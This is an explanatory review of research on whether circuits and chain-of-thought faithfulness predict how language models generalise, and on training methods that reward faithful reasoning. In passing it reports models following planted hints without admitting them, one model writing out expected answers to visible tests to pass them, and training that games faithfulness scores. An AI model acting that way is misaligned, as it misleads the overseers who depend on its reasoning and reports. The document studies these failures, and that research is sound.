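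*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes using circuits to improve models as well as to judge them. Researchers would identify the internal components that a model should rely on for unfamiliar inputs, then restrict it to those components or reward it during training for using them. The paper lists generalisation among the field's open challenges and suggests that this approach may help, but includes no experiment showing that it does.

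The usual tests can favour the wrong circuit. To test a circuit, researchers normally replace the signals from the rest of the network and check whether the model still gives the same answer, but this also changes the conditions under which the circuit operates. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that such a test can rank a circuit above one of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. A circuit may also explain only some examples of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found with one version of a task can work poorly on another. Examining a model's circuit for familiar questions may therefore reveal little about how the model will answer altered ones.

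A complete description of a model's mechanisms might avoid some of these problems, but it is hard to obtain. Li and colleagues found no simple account of how the nesting rule works even in bracket models with at most three layers. Chou and colleagues turned to markers partly because it was unclear how mechanistic methods could give concrete warnings about models in real use.

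## Does a model's stated reasoning show whether its answers will generalise?

Circuits are hard to find and harder to interpret, but many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it could help predict generalisation. If it shows the procedure the model used, and that procedure is valid and general, the model should also do well on new questions.

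A valid derivation shows that a model can produce the right procedure, but not that it will do so reliably. The model may not apply the same procedure to the next question, as GPT-4's uneven results on the problem about Alice's brothers and sisters suggest. It may also choose the right procedure but make a mistake while carrying it out, as probably happens in long Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

The other premise is that the chain of thought shows what the model did. Most of the research is about this premise, because a model can learn to write convincing explanations without using them to reach its answers.

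### Correct answers, valid reasoning and faithful reasoning

An answer is correct if it matches the facts. Reasoning is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if one of the premises is false. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the answer. The following invented examples show how these properties come apart:

| Question | What determined the answer | Written reasoning | Correct? | Valid? | Faithful? |
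|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify 16/64 | Crossing out the 6s | Cross out the 6 in both numbers, which leaves 1/4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| What is 17 × 6? I think it's 102 | The user's suggestion | 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so the answer is 102 | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many legs do five spiders have? | Multiplying 5 by the wrong number of legs | A spider has 6 legs, and 5 × 6 = 30 | No | Yes | Yes |

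Crossing out digits turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong, but the stated reasoning is faithful, so a reader can foresee the error. In the multiplication example, the answer and the steps are both right, but nothing in the text shows that the model will fail as soon as a user suggests a wrong number. The spider answer is wrong, but its method would work with the right number of legs, so a wrong answer can come from a better procedure than a correct one.

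Invalid reasoning can escape notice when the answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell valid from invalid reasoning using a model's internal activity. The classifier was right about 89% of the time on ordinary held-out cases, but did worse than chance on cases where invalid reasoning had fooled the model. The paper attributes this to a correct final answer gradually overriding the internal signs of an invalid argument. A developer who uses one model to check another's reasoning may therefore overrate invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

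### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers can't directly observe what determined a real model's answer, so they use indirect tests. In one common test, they ask the model a question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final responses, which are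 often all that a user reads.

A hint acts as a planted shortcut, so this test is directly relevant to generalisation. A model that follows hints will do worse on questions without them, and if it doesn't acknowledge a hint, its reasoning looks sounder than it is. But the test reveals only the shortcuts that researchers plant. The percentages also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

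In other tests, researchers delete a step from the model's reasoning, cut the chain short or insert a mistake, then check whether the final answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two conditions that such tests should examine. The chain must contain enough information to reach the answer (sufficiency), and the model must use the chain to reach it (necessity). If a model has already settled on an answer before writing its justification, the justification can meet the first condition but not the second.

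A newer test checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. This comes closest to testing generalisation, but the observer predicts what the model will answer, not whether the answer will be right.

### Are faithful explanations more often correct?

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts read each chain and judged whether it was faithful. They looked for gaps or contradictions in the argument, and for signs that the model had justified an answer after choosing it, such as discussing only the evidence for one option.

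The table shows the published counts for 1,183 chains. It also shows the different counts that *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports, based on the data Shen and colleagues released.

| Source of counts | Experts' label | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Faithful | 605 | 189 | 76% |
| Original paper | Unfaithful | 185 | 204 | 48% |
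| Released data | Faithful | 682 | 281 | 71% |
| Released data | Unfaithful | 107 | 233 | 31% |

In both versions, faithful chains ended in a correct answer much more often than unfaithful ones, but the relationship is loose. In the published counts, 67% of all answers were correct, compared with 76% of answers from faithful chains. The correlation between faithfulness and correctness was 0.286.

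Some of this correlation may come from how the experts worked. They could judge only the text, and gaps and contradictions are signs of bad reasoning as well as unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues think the experts could probably also see whether each answer was right. In the released data, a wrong answer predicted the label "unfaithful" better than any of the formulas tested. Some labels also look doubtful. In one published example, a model reasons that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and so never stood for a longer phrase. The experts marked this chain unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning, but no earlier step seems to conflict with the conclusion.

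The relationship can also reverse between models, so choosing the model with more faithful explanations can mean choosing the less accurate one. On the algebra questions, Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%), but a larger share of its reasoning chains were unfaithful (26% against 22%).

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness. They use a different definition, which concerns how the steps of a chain depend on each other. Suppose a model works out the price of some apples, then the price of some pears, then remarks that fruit is healthy, and finally adds the two prices. The sum follows from the prices, so the model's prediction of it should depend on them. If deleting the remark about health also changes the probabilities the model gives to the final step, the model relies on something its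 argument doesn't account for. Liu and colleagues define

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

where D₂ is the dependence on earlier steps that the argument uses and D₁ is the additional dependence on other earlier steps. If D₂ is 4 bits and D₁ is 1 bit, the unfaithfulness is 20%. Another language model identifies which steps support which.

They applied this measure to five models, using two mathematics tests and a test that requires combining facts from several documents. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, wrong answers had somewhat higher unfaithfulness on the mathematics tests (differences of 0.19 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1) and somewhat lower unfaithfulness on the document test (−0.18). The measure did predict uncertainty, which was higher when the final answer depended more on steps outside the argument. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and tests.

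The two studies can both be right. Shen and colleagues' experts penalised explanations that looked incomplete or inconsistent, and such explanations often accompany wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' measure does not assess whether the argument is sound, so a model that faithfully follows a bad argument scores well. It also measures only how the written steps depend on one another, so a model that answers directly from the question without using those steps does not necessarily score badly. Faithfulness seems to predict correctness mainly when its definition includes some signs of sound reasoning.

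Shen and colleagues also found that, in the biology test, 20% of chains were unfaithful on in-distribution questions, compared with 74% on out-of-distribution ones. They don't explain how they divided the questions. The result suggests that explanations become less faithful when questions are unfamiliar. It doesn't suggest that a faithful explanation of a familiar question predicts success on an unfamiliar one, which would be more useful to know.

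### When is written reasoning only decoration?

A chain of thought can't show how a model reaches its answer if the model doesn't use that reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors in Gemma 2 9B's reasoning to test whether the model used it. They took questions the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the correct answer, the altered step had not determined it.

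| Test | Accuracy before any change | Wrong answers after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model's answers depended more on the written steps when the task was harder for it. Jia and Mu had planted wrong numbers in GSM8K and wrong statements in the other tests, so they also swapped the two kinds of error. Wrong statements misled the model in only 6.5% of GSM8K cases, while wrong numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The kind of error therefore doesn't explain the pattern. They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, planted errors had less effect overall, and difficulty made less difference.

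A model's written steps matter least on tasks where it gets nearly everything right, which are also the tasks where test accuracy is little help in predicting which answers will hold up elsewhere. This limits the use of those steps as a check beyond test accuracy. However, a model that ignores an error planted in its steps isn't necessarily ignoring its own reasoning. It may have noticed the mistake and silently corrected it, as a good reasoner should. A model that is misled may be too weak to notice the error.

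Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were favourable, its answer changed 0.1% of the time, and they call such reasoning decoration. o4-mini's answers on GSM8K changed 88% of the time, which they call genuine reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the GSM8K problems when it reasoned in writing and only 2% when it had to answer immediately, but removing any one sentence changed its answer in about 1% of cases. They call this scaffolding, meaning that the model needs to write something but no particular sentence seems to matter.

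Redundancy could also explain the Kimi result. If a chain states a price, uses it and then repeats the total, deleting one of these sentences loses nothing. Angdembay and colleagues have evidence that this is a serious problem for tests based on removing steps. They examined a score of this kind that comes with the FaithCoT-Bench data:

score = the average, over all steps, of the change in the answer's probability when that step is removed

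A high score is supposed to mean that a chain is faithful. A score that worked perfectly would rank every chain the experts called faithful above every chain they called unfaithful. Guessing would rank half of these faithful-unfaithful pairs correctly, but this score ranked only 35% correctly. Among correct answers, the faithful chains averaged 0.23 and the unfaithful ones 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can work out a missing step again, so removing the step has little effect. A model that has written a justification for an answer it couldn't otherwise reach may be unable to recover.

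The experts' labels are uncertain, so Angdembay and colleagues repeated the test on answers that models had changed to match a hint without mentioning it. The score again pointed the wrong way for both Llama and Qwen. The effect of removing steps therefore does not prove that reasoning is decorative when it is small, or genuine when it is large.

Replacing the whole chain of thought gives stronger evidence that its content can be irrelevant. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes 2025 experiments in which Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text without lowering its performance on a formal reasoning task. In a 2024 study, even strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. Kambhampati thinks the text mainly helps the model retrieve something useful, as mumbling can jog a person's memory.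 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and thinks current models reason in their chains of thought much as people do.

The dots show that extra text can help a model without meaning anything, but not that the text is usually meaningless. Jia and Mu's results on hard tasks are good evidence that it often matters. Kambhampati's and Bubeck's views may also apply to different models, since laboratories outside the large companies mostly experiment on smaller open ones.

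### Using explanations to predict other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the most favourable case for explanations. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for example whether a patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess how the first would judge a similar case, with and without access to the explanation. The similar cases came from the same datasets and differed from the original in at most two features, such as age or blood pressure. Mayne and colleagues define the benefit of the explanation as

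gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% of the time with it, its error rate falls by a third, so the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Using the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations they wrote for users led to the same conclusion.

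Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked what a self-driving car should do if it could either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers are equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it contradicted that principle by choosing to swerve into the men.

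Explanations might also help because any sensible account of a decision gives the predictor some context. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its own decisions that other models' explanations lack, but another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

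This method is attractive for studying generalisation mainly because an explanation can be useful even if it describes a bad rule. If an image model explains that it identifies cows by the grass around them, an observer can predict that it will fail on a beach. But a high gain doesn't mean the model's answers are right. Since the related cases differ so little from the originals, the study also doesn't show whether explanations remain useful for inputs from a different source.

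### Answers without visible reasoning

All these methods examine written reasoning, but capable models increasingly solve problems without writing any. Basu and Chakraborty found that GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of their medical questions with a single token, such as the letter of the chosen option, so step-by-step tests can't be applied to those answers. Jia and Mu's results suggest that the problem will grow, because if a model relies on its written steps only when a task is hard for it, the steps will reveal little on more tasks as the model improves.

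Outsiders also can't read all the reasoning that models do write. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. Researchers who test these models through their public interfaces may be testing a summary or a separate explanation.

### Evidence from rewritten questions

Developers want to know whether a model's answer will stay correct when the question changes, and correctness on the same question is only a proxy for that. Two studies compared models' reasoning on original and altered questions. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the explanations stayed as coherent. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a language model rated reasoning from 0 to 100. Reasoning that led to correct answers got higher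 ratings, and altering the questions lowered the average rating by about 2 points, a difference that would be hard to notice in any single explanation.

Both studies looked at the reasoning that models wrote for the altered questions, but a useful warning would have to come earlier, from the reasoning on the original question. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) sets nearly the same task, asking competitors to predict whether a model that has solved a mathematics problem will also solve rewritten versions of it. The organisers expect that the model's ordinary response to the original problem usually won't be enough to tell.

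*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that doesn't read the chain of thought. It uses a model's internal representation of the problem to estimate how long a reference model would reason about it, and predicts that answers to easier problems will survive. It was right on 28 of 34 labelled examples, compared with 18 for always making the same prediction for a given model and 24 for using only the length of the problem. On the competition's 14 hidden cases for small models, the advantage shrank to 10 against 9.

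The relationship reversed on another set of problems, where answers to easier problems were less likely to survive rewriting. Most labels in the two sets came from different kinds of rewriting. In the competition, answers mainly failed when the organisers added a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the right response was to say no solution exists. In the other set, they mainly failed when the problem was moved to a new setting. An answer can survive one kind of change but not the other, and good reasoning about the original problem doesn't show whether the model would notice a contradictory premise in a rewritten version.

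Ishraq and colleagues found one hint of a link with written reasoning. Answers that survived tended to have shorter chains of thought, and ranking by length ordered 71% of pairs correctly. But the margin of error ran from 45% to 94%, so the link could be chance. They also compared 20 pairs of answers in which two small models had solved the same problem, and both answers had the same label in every pair. In this sample, survival seems to have depended more on the problem than on which model solved it, so differences between the models' reasoning would explain little of it.

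A direct test of the original argument would rate the validity and faithfulness of the reasoning behind correct answers to equally difficult problems, then check which problems the model still answers correctly after they are rewritten. None of these studies did that. Shen and colleagues relate faithfulness to correctness on the same questions, and Mayne and colleagues relate explanations to a model's behaviour on very similar questions, whether right or wrong. The test would also need more data than the competition provides. Ishraq and colleagues had between 33 and 61 labelled examples, and they estimate that reliably detecting effects of the size they observed would take 63 to 320. A developer who already has rewritten versions of the questions can learn more by asking the model to answer them than by studying its explanations of the originals.

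## Can models be selected or trained for faithful reasoning, and does that help them generalise?

If faithful reasoning helps a model reach good answers, then training for it should also improve the model's answers to unfamiliar questions. If it only tends to accompany good answers, its absence is at best a warning sign. Several training methods from 2026 make models report more of what influenced their answers, but there is much less evidence that this reporting improves the answers.

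### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

In reinforcement learning, an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for both, which in plain notation are:

- outcome reward: R = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise
- process reward: R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the score of step t

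A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s earns the full outcome reward, because 1/4 is correct. A process reward would penalise the invalid step. But process rewards usually measure whether steps are correct, not whether they are faithful, so a model that copies a user's correct answer and then adds a valid calculation would earn the full reward under both.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that outcome feedback was enough to get final answers right and needed fewer labels. Process feedback, or an approximation of it, helped when the steps also had to be right.

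Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained reward models to score solutions to competition mathematics problems. The reward models trained on the same solutions but with different kinds of label: whether the final answer was correct, whether a larger reward model accepted the whole solution, or how that larger model rated each step. Each reward model then selected the solution it scored highest out of 500 for each test problem.

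Step labels gave the best results. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts their advantage over outcome labels at about 8%. Labels for whole solutions also did better than checking final answers, although both provide one label per solution, probably because the larger model rejected some correct answers that followed from bad reasoning. Step labels also provide more information. According to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), process supervision reveals the reward for every step instead of only the total, as outcome supervision does. Training on steps could therefore help because it rewards better reasoning or because it provides this extra information, and the same ambiguity affects the newer methods.

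### Answers, models and training

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models to choose among answers from one model. This can raise accuracy without changing the model, but it requires generating many answers to each question. A developer could also use faithfulness to choose among trained models with equal test scores, or to shape training.

Success at one of these uses is weak evidence of success at the others. Using a score to pick the best of 500 answers to the same question doesn't involve comparing models, and differences between models can be misleading. For example, on the algebra questions of Shen and colleagues, the more faithful model was less accurate.

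### How unfaithful reasoning arises

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied the origin of unfaithful reasoning in small transformers. Each training example was a short calculation modulo 97, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

In some examples, the researchers replaced a number in the problem or in the middle step with a random one but kept the original answer. Without this noise, a network can fit the data perfectly by calculating the answer either from the middle step, which takes one operation, or from the original problem, which takes two. To find out which method a network had learned, they changed the middle step and checked whether its answer changed too.

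The networks used the middle steps when few of them were wrong. Above a certain noise level, which depended on how noisy the problems were, the networks increasingly ignored the middle step. Wang and colleagues attribute the initial preference to simplicity, which is supported by the finding that networks tolerated more noise in the middle step when the original problem needed an extra operation.

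Longer training could also make a network less faithful. When 1% of problems and 10% of middle steps contained noise, the network at first followed the middle step. It then became uncertain whenever the step conflicted with the problem, and finally ignored the step. Ignoring the step is more accurate on these data because the problem is more reliable, so unfaithful reasoning is not always a symptom of overfitting.

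Wang and colleagues also conclude that shortcuts encourage networks to skip steps, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their shortcut problems include calculations that end in multiplication by zero. Changing the middle step of such a problem can't change the answer, so even a faithful network would look as if it had ignored that step.

*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in language models that carry out household tasks, science experiments and software operations in simulated environments. At several checkpoints, the researchers compared the action a model chose after written reasoning with the action it chose when it had to act immediately. Both kinds of action improved at about the same rate, so the advantage from reasoning stayed roughly constant. Later checkpoints were also less likely to change their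 action when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a passage that supported a different action. The models could therefore use much of what they had learned from examples of reasoning even when they acted immediately.

The researchers think this happens because an agent's prompt contains a long history from which the model can often guess the next action. On tests with short prompts, such as mathematics problems, the actions with and without reasoning did not become more alike during training.

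Liu and colleagues then left out the loss on the final action in a random 30% of training examples, but kept the loss on the reasoning. With reinforcement learning, this raised success on unfamiliar tasks by 2 to 8 percentage points for both model sizes in all three environments. The average gain was 4.3 points on unfamiliar tasks and 2.2 on familiar ones. Extra supervision can't explain these gains, because the method reduces the amount of supervision.

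However, weakening the loss on actions might help simply by reducing overfitting. In the fine-tuning experiments, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the household tasks from 0.55 to between 0.60 and 0.63, and leaving out the action loss in 70% of examples had about the same effect as leaving it out in 10%. If the method worked by making the model depend on its reasoning, the larger share would probably have had a larger effect.

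### FaithRL

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, reward models for using the right evidence. The training questions come from MuSiQue, a dataset in which a model must combine facts from several documents. Some questions lack a necessary document, and the correct response is then "I don't know". If the base model answers a share x of questions correctly and a share y wrongly, the reward is:

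- y for a correct response
- 0 for refusing a question that the documents do answer
- −x for a wrong answer

With x = 0.59 and y = 0.16, guessing at an answerable question is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 79% chance of being right, since 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.16) = 0.79.

A larger language model also checks whether each step relies only on the necessary documents. Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that generates several responses to a question and compares their rewards. FaithRL reinforces only the supported steps in responses that score above the group's average, and discourages only the unsupported steps in those that score below it. "Faithful" here means supported by evidence, which isn't quite the same as reflecting what determined the answer.

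Gui and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Qwen, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO hardly changed it. But these figures come from the training data and use the criterion that FaithRL rewards. A better test is mathematics, which was not part of the training:

| Test | Method | Correct answers | Supported steps | Supported steps in correct answers | Supported steps in wrong answers |
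|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GRPO | 72.3% | 67.5% | 72.7% | 55.4% |
| GSM8K | FaithRL | 86.9% | 74.1% | 79.5% | 42.6% |
| MATH500 | GRPO | 46.6% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 41.0% |
| MATH500 | FaithRL | 53.6% | 52.3% | 64.2% | 41.0% |

The gains in accuracy are large, but the comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so FaithRL may have improved the model's mathematics or only damaged it less than GRPO did. The step scores also partly measure correctness, because a step counted as supported if it agreed with the reference solution.

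Experiments on questions with documents show what each part of FaithRL contributes. These are Qwen's averages over three datasets:

| Method | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the new reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with step checking | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| FaithRL (both) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The new reward accounts for most of the reduction in wrong answers. Step checking raised the share of correct responses by 2.6 points when combined with that reward, but lowered it by 5 points on its own. Rewarding supported steps therefore doesn't reliably make a model more accurate.

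### CRoS

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, reward a model when its answer depends on the order of its reasoning. They shuffle the steps of a chain of thought and measure how much less probable the answer becomes:

F = log p(answer | original reasoning) − average of log p(answer | shuffled reasoning)

If shuffling lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.8 to 0.2, F is ln 4, or about 1.39. A frozen copy of the base model calculates these probabilities. The method then ranks the correct responses to each question by F and adds a bonus for high ranks and a penalty for low ones, but gives wrong responses neither.

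The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They also tried four older scores as rewards, two of them from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). The last column below shows how often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer.

| Reward added to correctness | Familiar puzzles | Unfamiliar puzzles | Acknowledged hints |
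|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Answer changes if the reasoning stops early | 33.0% | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| Answer becomes less probable without some steps | 32.5% | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Answer changes if steps contain mistakes | 34.5% | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| Reasoning is sufficient to reach the answer | 31.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Answer depends on the order of steps (CRoS) | 34.5% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

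CRoS did best on unfamiliar puzzles, but its lead is uncertain. It beat the ordinary reward by 5 points on a test of 500 puzzles, where each score has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Yu and colleagues also got a more precise estimate by sampling many responses to each puzzle. The average success rate of a single response was 45.8% with CRoS and 44.2% with the ordinary reward, a lead of 1.6 points.

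CRoS also made the model easier to mislead. Its score for giving in to hints rose to 0.218, compared with 0.139 for the ordinary reward and 0.106 for the untrained model. It declined to answer only 4.0% of impossible questions, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary reward and 11.3% for the untrained model. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is also more likely to repeat an answer it should have withheld. The model became more open about hints but also followed them more often, which would make its answers less reliable when a hint is wrong.

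### More open reasoning without better answers

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* separates these two effects more clearly. It keeps the ordinary reward and changes only how training updates the model. In the most successful version, the error signal adjusts the parameters only through the reasoning-token positions, which should discourage the model from learning to answer directly from the question.

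*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes three experiments:

- Gemma 3 1B learned arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. The new method made the model mention hints more often and gave it higher accuracy when the hint was wrong.
- Gemma 3 4B learned to repair programs and got a reward for passing visible tests. With every method, it learned to write out the expected answers to those tests, and it passed only about 32% of hidden ones. The new method mainly made the model more likely to reveal this trick in its reasoning.
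- Qwen2.5 7B trained on mathematics problems without hints. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was the same as after normal training, and it followed wrong hints about as often. But it continued to mention the hints it followed, while the normally trained model did so less and less.

The mathematics experiment is the most relevant to generalisation because the model had not seen wrong hints before. The model was still open about these hints, but it was no less likely to follow them.

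Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a second model, the simulator, to predict answers to changed questions. In the main version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. If the simulator predicts wrongly, the model rewrites its own reasoning until the prediction is right. Training then makes the helpful reasoning more probable and the unhelpful reasoning less so. For a helpful response with probability p⁺ and an unhelpful one with probability p⁻, the loss is

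−w log p⁺ − 0.4 w log(1 − p⁻)

where the weight w depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. The full formula also includes a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero.

Hase and Potts trained models with up to 235 billion parameters, usually on 1,000 questions. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator went from detecting 12% of the influential cues in gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to detecting 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The improvement extended to unfamiliar cues and, in a smaller model, to three unfamiliar datasets, but mostly not to cues that argue against an answer. When questions were changed in more varied ways, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this was because the answers had become more predictable, not because the reasoning had become more informative.

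The method did not improve accuracy, which typically changed by 1 or 2 points, usually downward. It rewards a model for admitting that it followed a cue, not for ignoring the cue, so it was not meant to make answers more accurate. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and added that they thought it wasn't. After training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that it was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its answer to the user's view, and answered that it wasn't wrong. A reader can use this reasoning to predict how the model would answer without the user's opinion, but the answer is no better than before.

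### Does faithfulness cause the improvement?

FaithRL and CRoS both improved accuracy on some unfamiliar questions compared with ordinary training, but greater faithfulness may not be the reason, because both also give the model more to learn from. Under GRPO with only a correctness reward, the model learns nothing from a question if all its responses are correct, because none scores above the average. Ranking the correct responses gives them different scores, so the model can learn from that question too. Any additional score would do this, whether or not it measured faithfulness.

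The four rival rewards in the CRoS experiment partly control for the effect of extra feedback. They also rank correct responses, but two of them made the model worse on unfamiliar puzzles than no training did (34.2% against 37.0%), so extra feedback alone is not enough to explain the CRoS result. However, these two rewards also cut the reasoning to less than a fifth of its usual length, so they don't provide a fair comparison between faithful and unfaithful reasoning of similar quality.

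A fairer control would shuffle the CRoS scores among the correct responses to each question. The model would get just as much feedback, but with no information about faithfulness. If it still did better on unfamiliar puzzles, the extra feedback would be the likely cause. For FaithRL, researchers could use the same number of checks but reward every correct step, whether or not the answer depends on it.

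Training many models with the same reward but different random seeds would also help. Among those with equal accuracy on familiar questions, the ones with more faithful reasoning should do better on unfamiliar questions. Researchers could then make the models answer immediately, as Liu and colleagues did with agents. Any advantage that the more faithful models kept could not depend on written reasoning.

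Information-flow training is the closest thing to such a control so far, because it adds no reward and no labels. It made reasoning more faithful by several measures but left accuracy on ordinary mathematics questions unchanged. Together with the results of Hase and Potts, this suggests that models can become much more faithful without generalising better. The better resistance to wrong hints in the arithmetic experiment is evidence that faithfulness does help generalisation, but it comes from a 1-billion-parameter model tested on the task it was trained on.

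### Could faithfulness break a tie between models?

None of these studies set out to choose between finished models with equal test scores. The CRoS results allow a small, unplanned test of this, because three of the trained models scored 34.5% on familiar puzzles. Choosing the one that acknowledged hints most often would have picked CRoS, which also did best on unfamiliar puzzles. But of the other two, the model trained only on correctness acknowledged more hints than the one trained with planted mistakes (18.8% against 16.1%) and did slightly worse on unfamiliar puzzles (41.8% against 43.0%).

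Three models trained with different rewards are not enough to settle the question. A proper test would need many models with equal scores and a measure of faithfulness chosen in advance. It should also compare the results with those of a simpler method, such as picking the checkpoint that does best on a few behavioural tests.

### When a faithfulness score becomes a target

Training a model on a faithfulness score can make the score a poor measure of that model's faithfulness, even if it works well for models that were never trained on it. Training reinforces any change that raises the score, including changes that have nothing to do with faithfulness.

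The rival rewards in the CRoS experiment are a clear example. Two of them gave a higher score if removing part of the reasoning affected the answer. A model can achieve this by writing so little useful reasoning that it has to guess, because a guess changes easily. With these rewards, the average reasoning length fell from 1,890 tokens to 350 and 316, and only 27% and 30% of the chains explicitly derived the answer. With the reward based on planted mistakes, the model checked its work less and left more of the mistakes uncorrected. The share of responses with signs of self-correction fell from 18% to 12%.

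Yu and colleagues argue that shuffling avoids these problems because it keeps the content of every step. Their model did write chains of nearly normal length, and 74% of them derived the answer. But the score can still be misleading when a model solves a problem by checking several independent cases whose order doesn't matter. Shuffling then has little effect, even though the answer depends on every check.

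*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats faithful reasoning as one kind of consistency, in which a model's explanation has to match its behaviour on related inputs. A model could satisfy a consistency requirement by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict anything, so the paper suggests also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

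A score can also include a penalty for the most obvious trick. If training rewarded only the detection of influential cues, a model could claim that every cue had influenced it. Hase and Potts measure success by

√(share of influential cues detected × share of other cases correctly cleared)

A model that always blamed the cue would score 0, because it would never be cleared when the cue had no influence.

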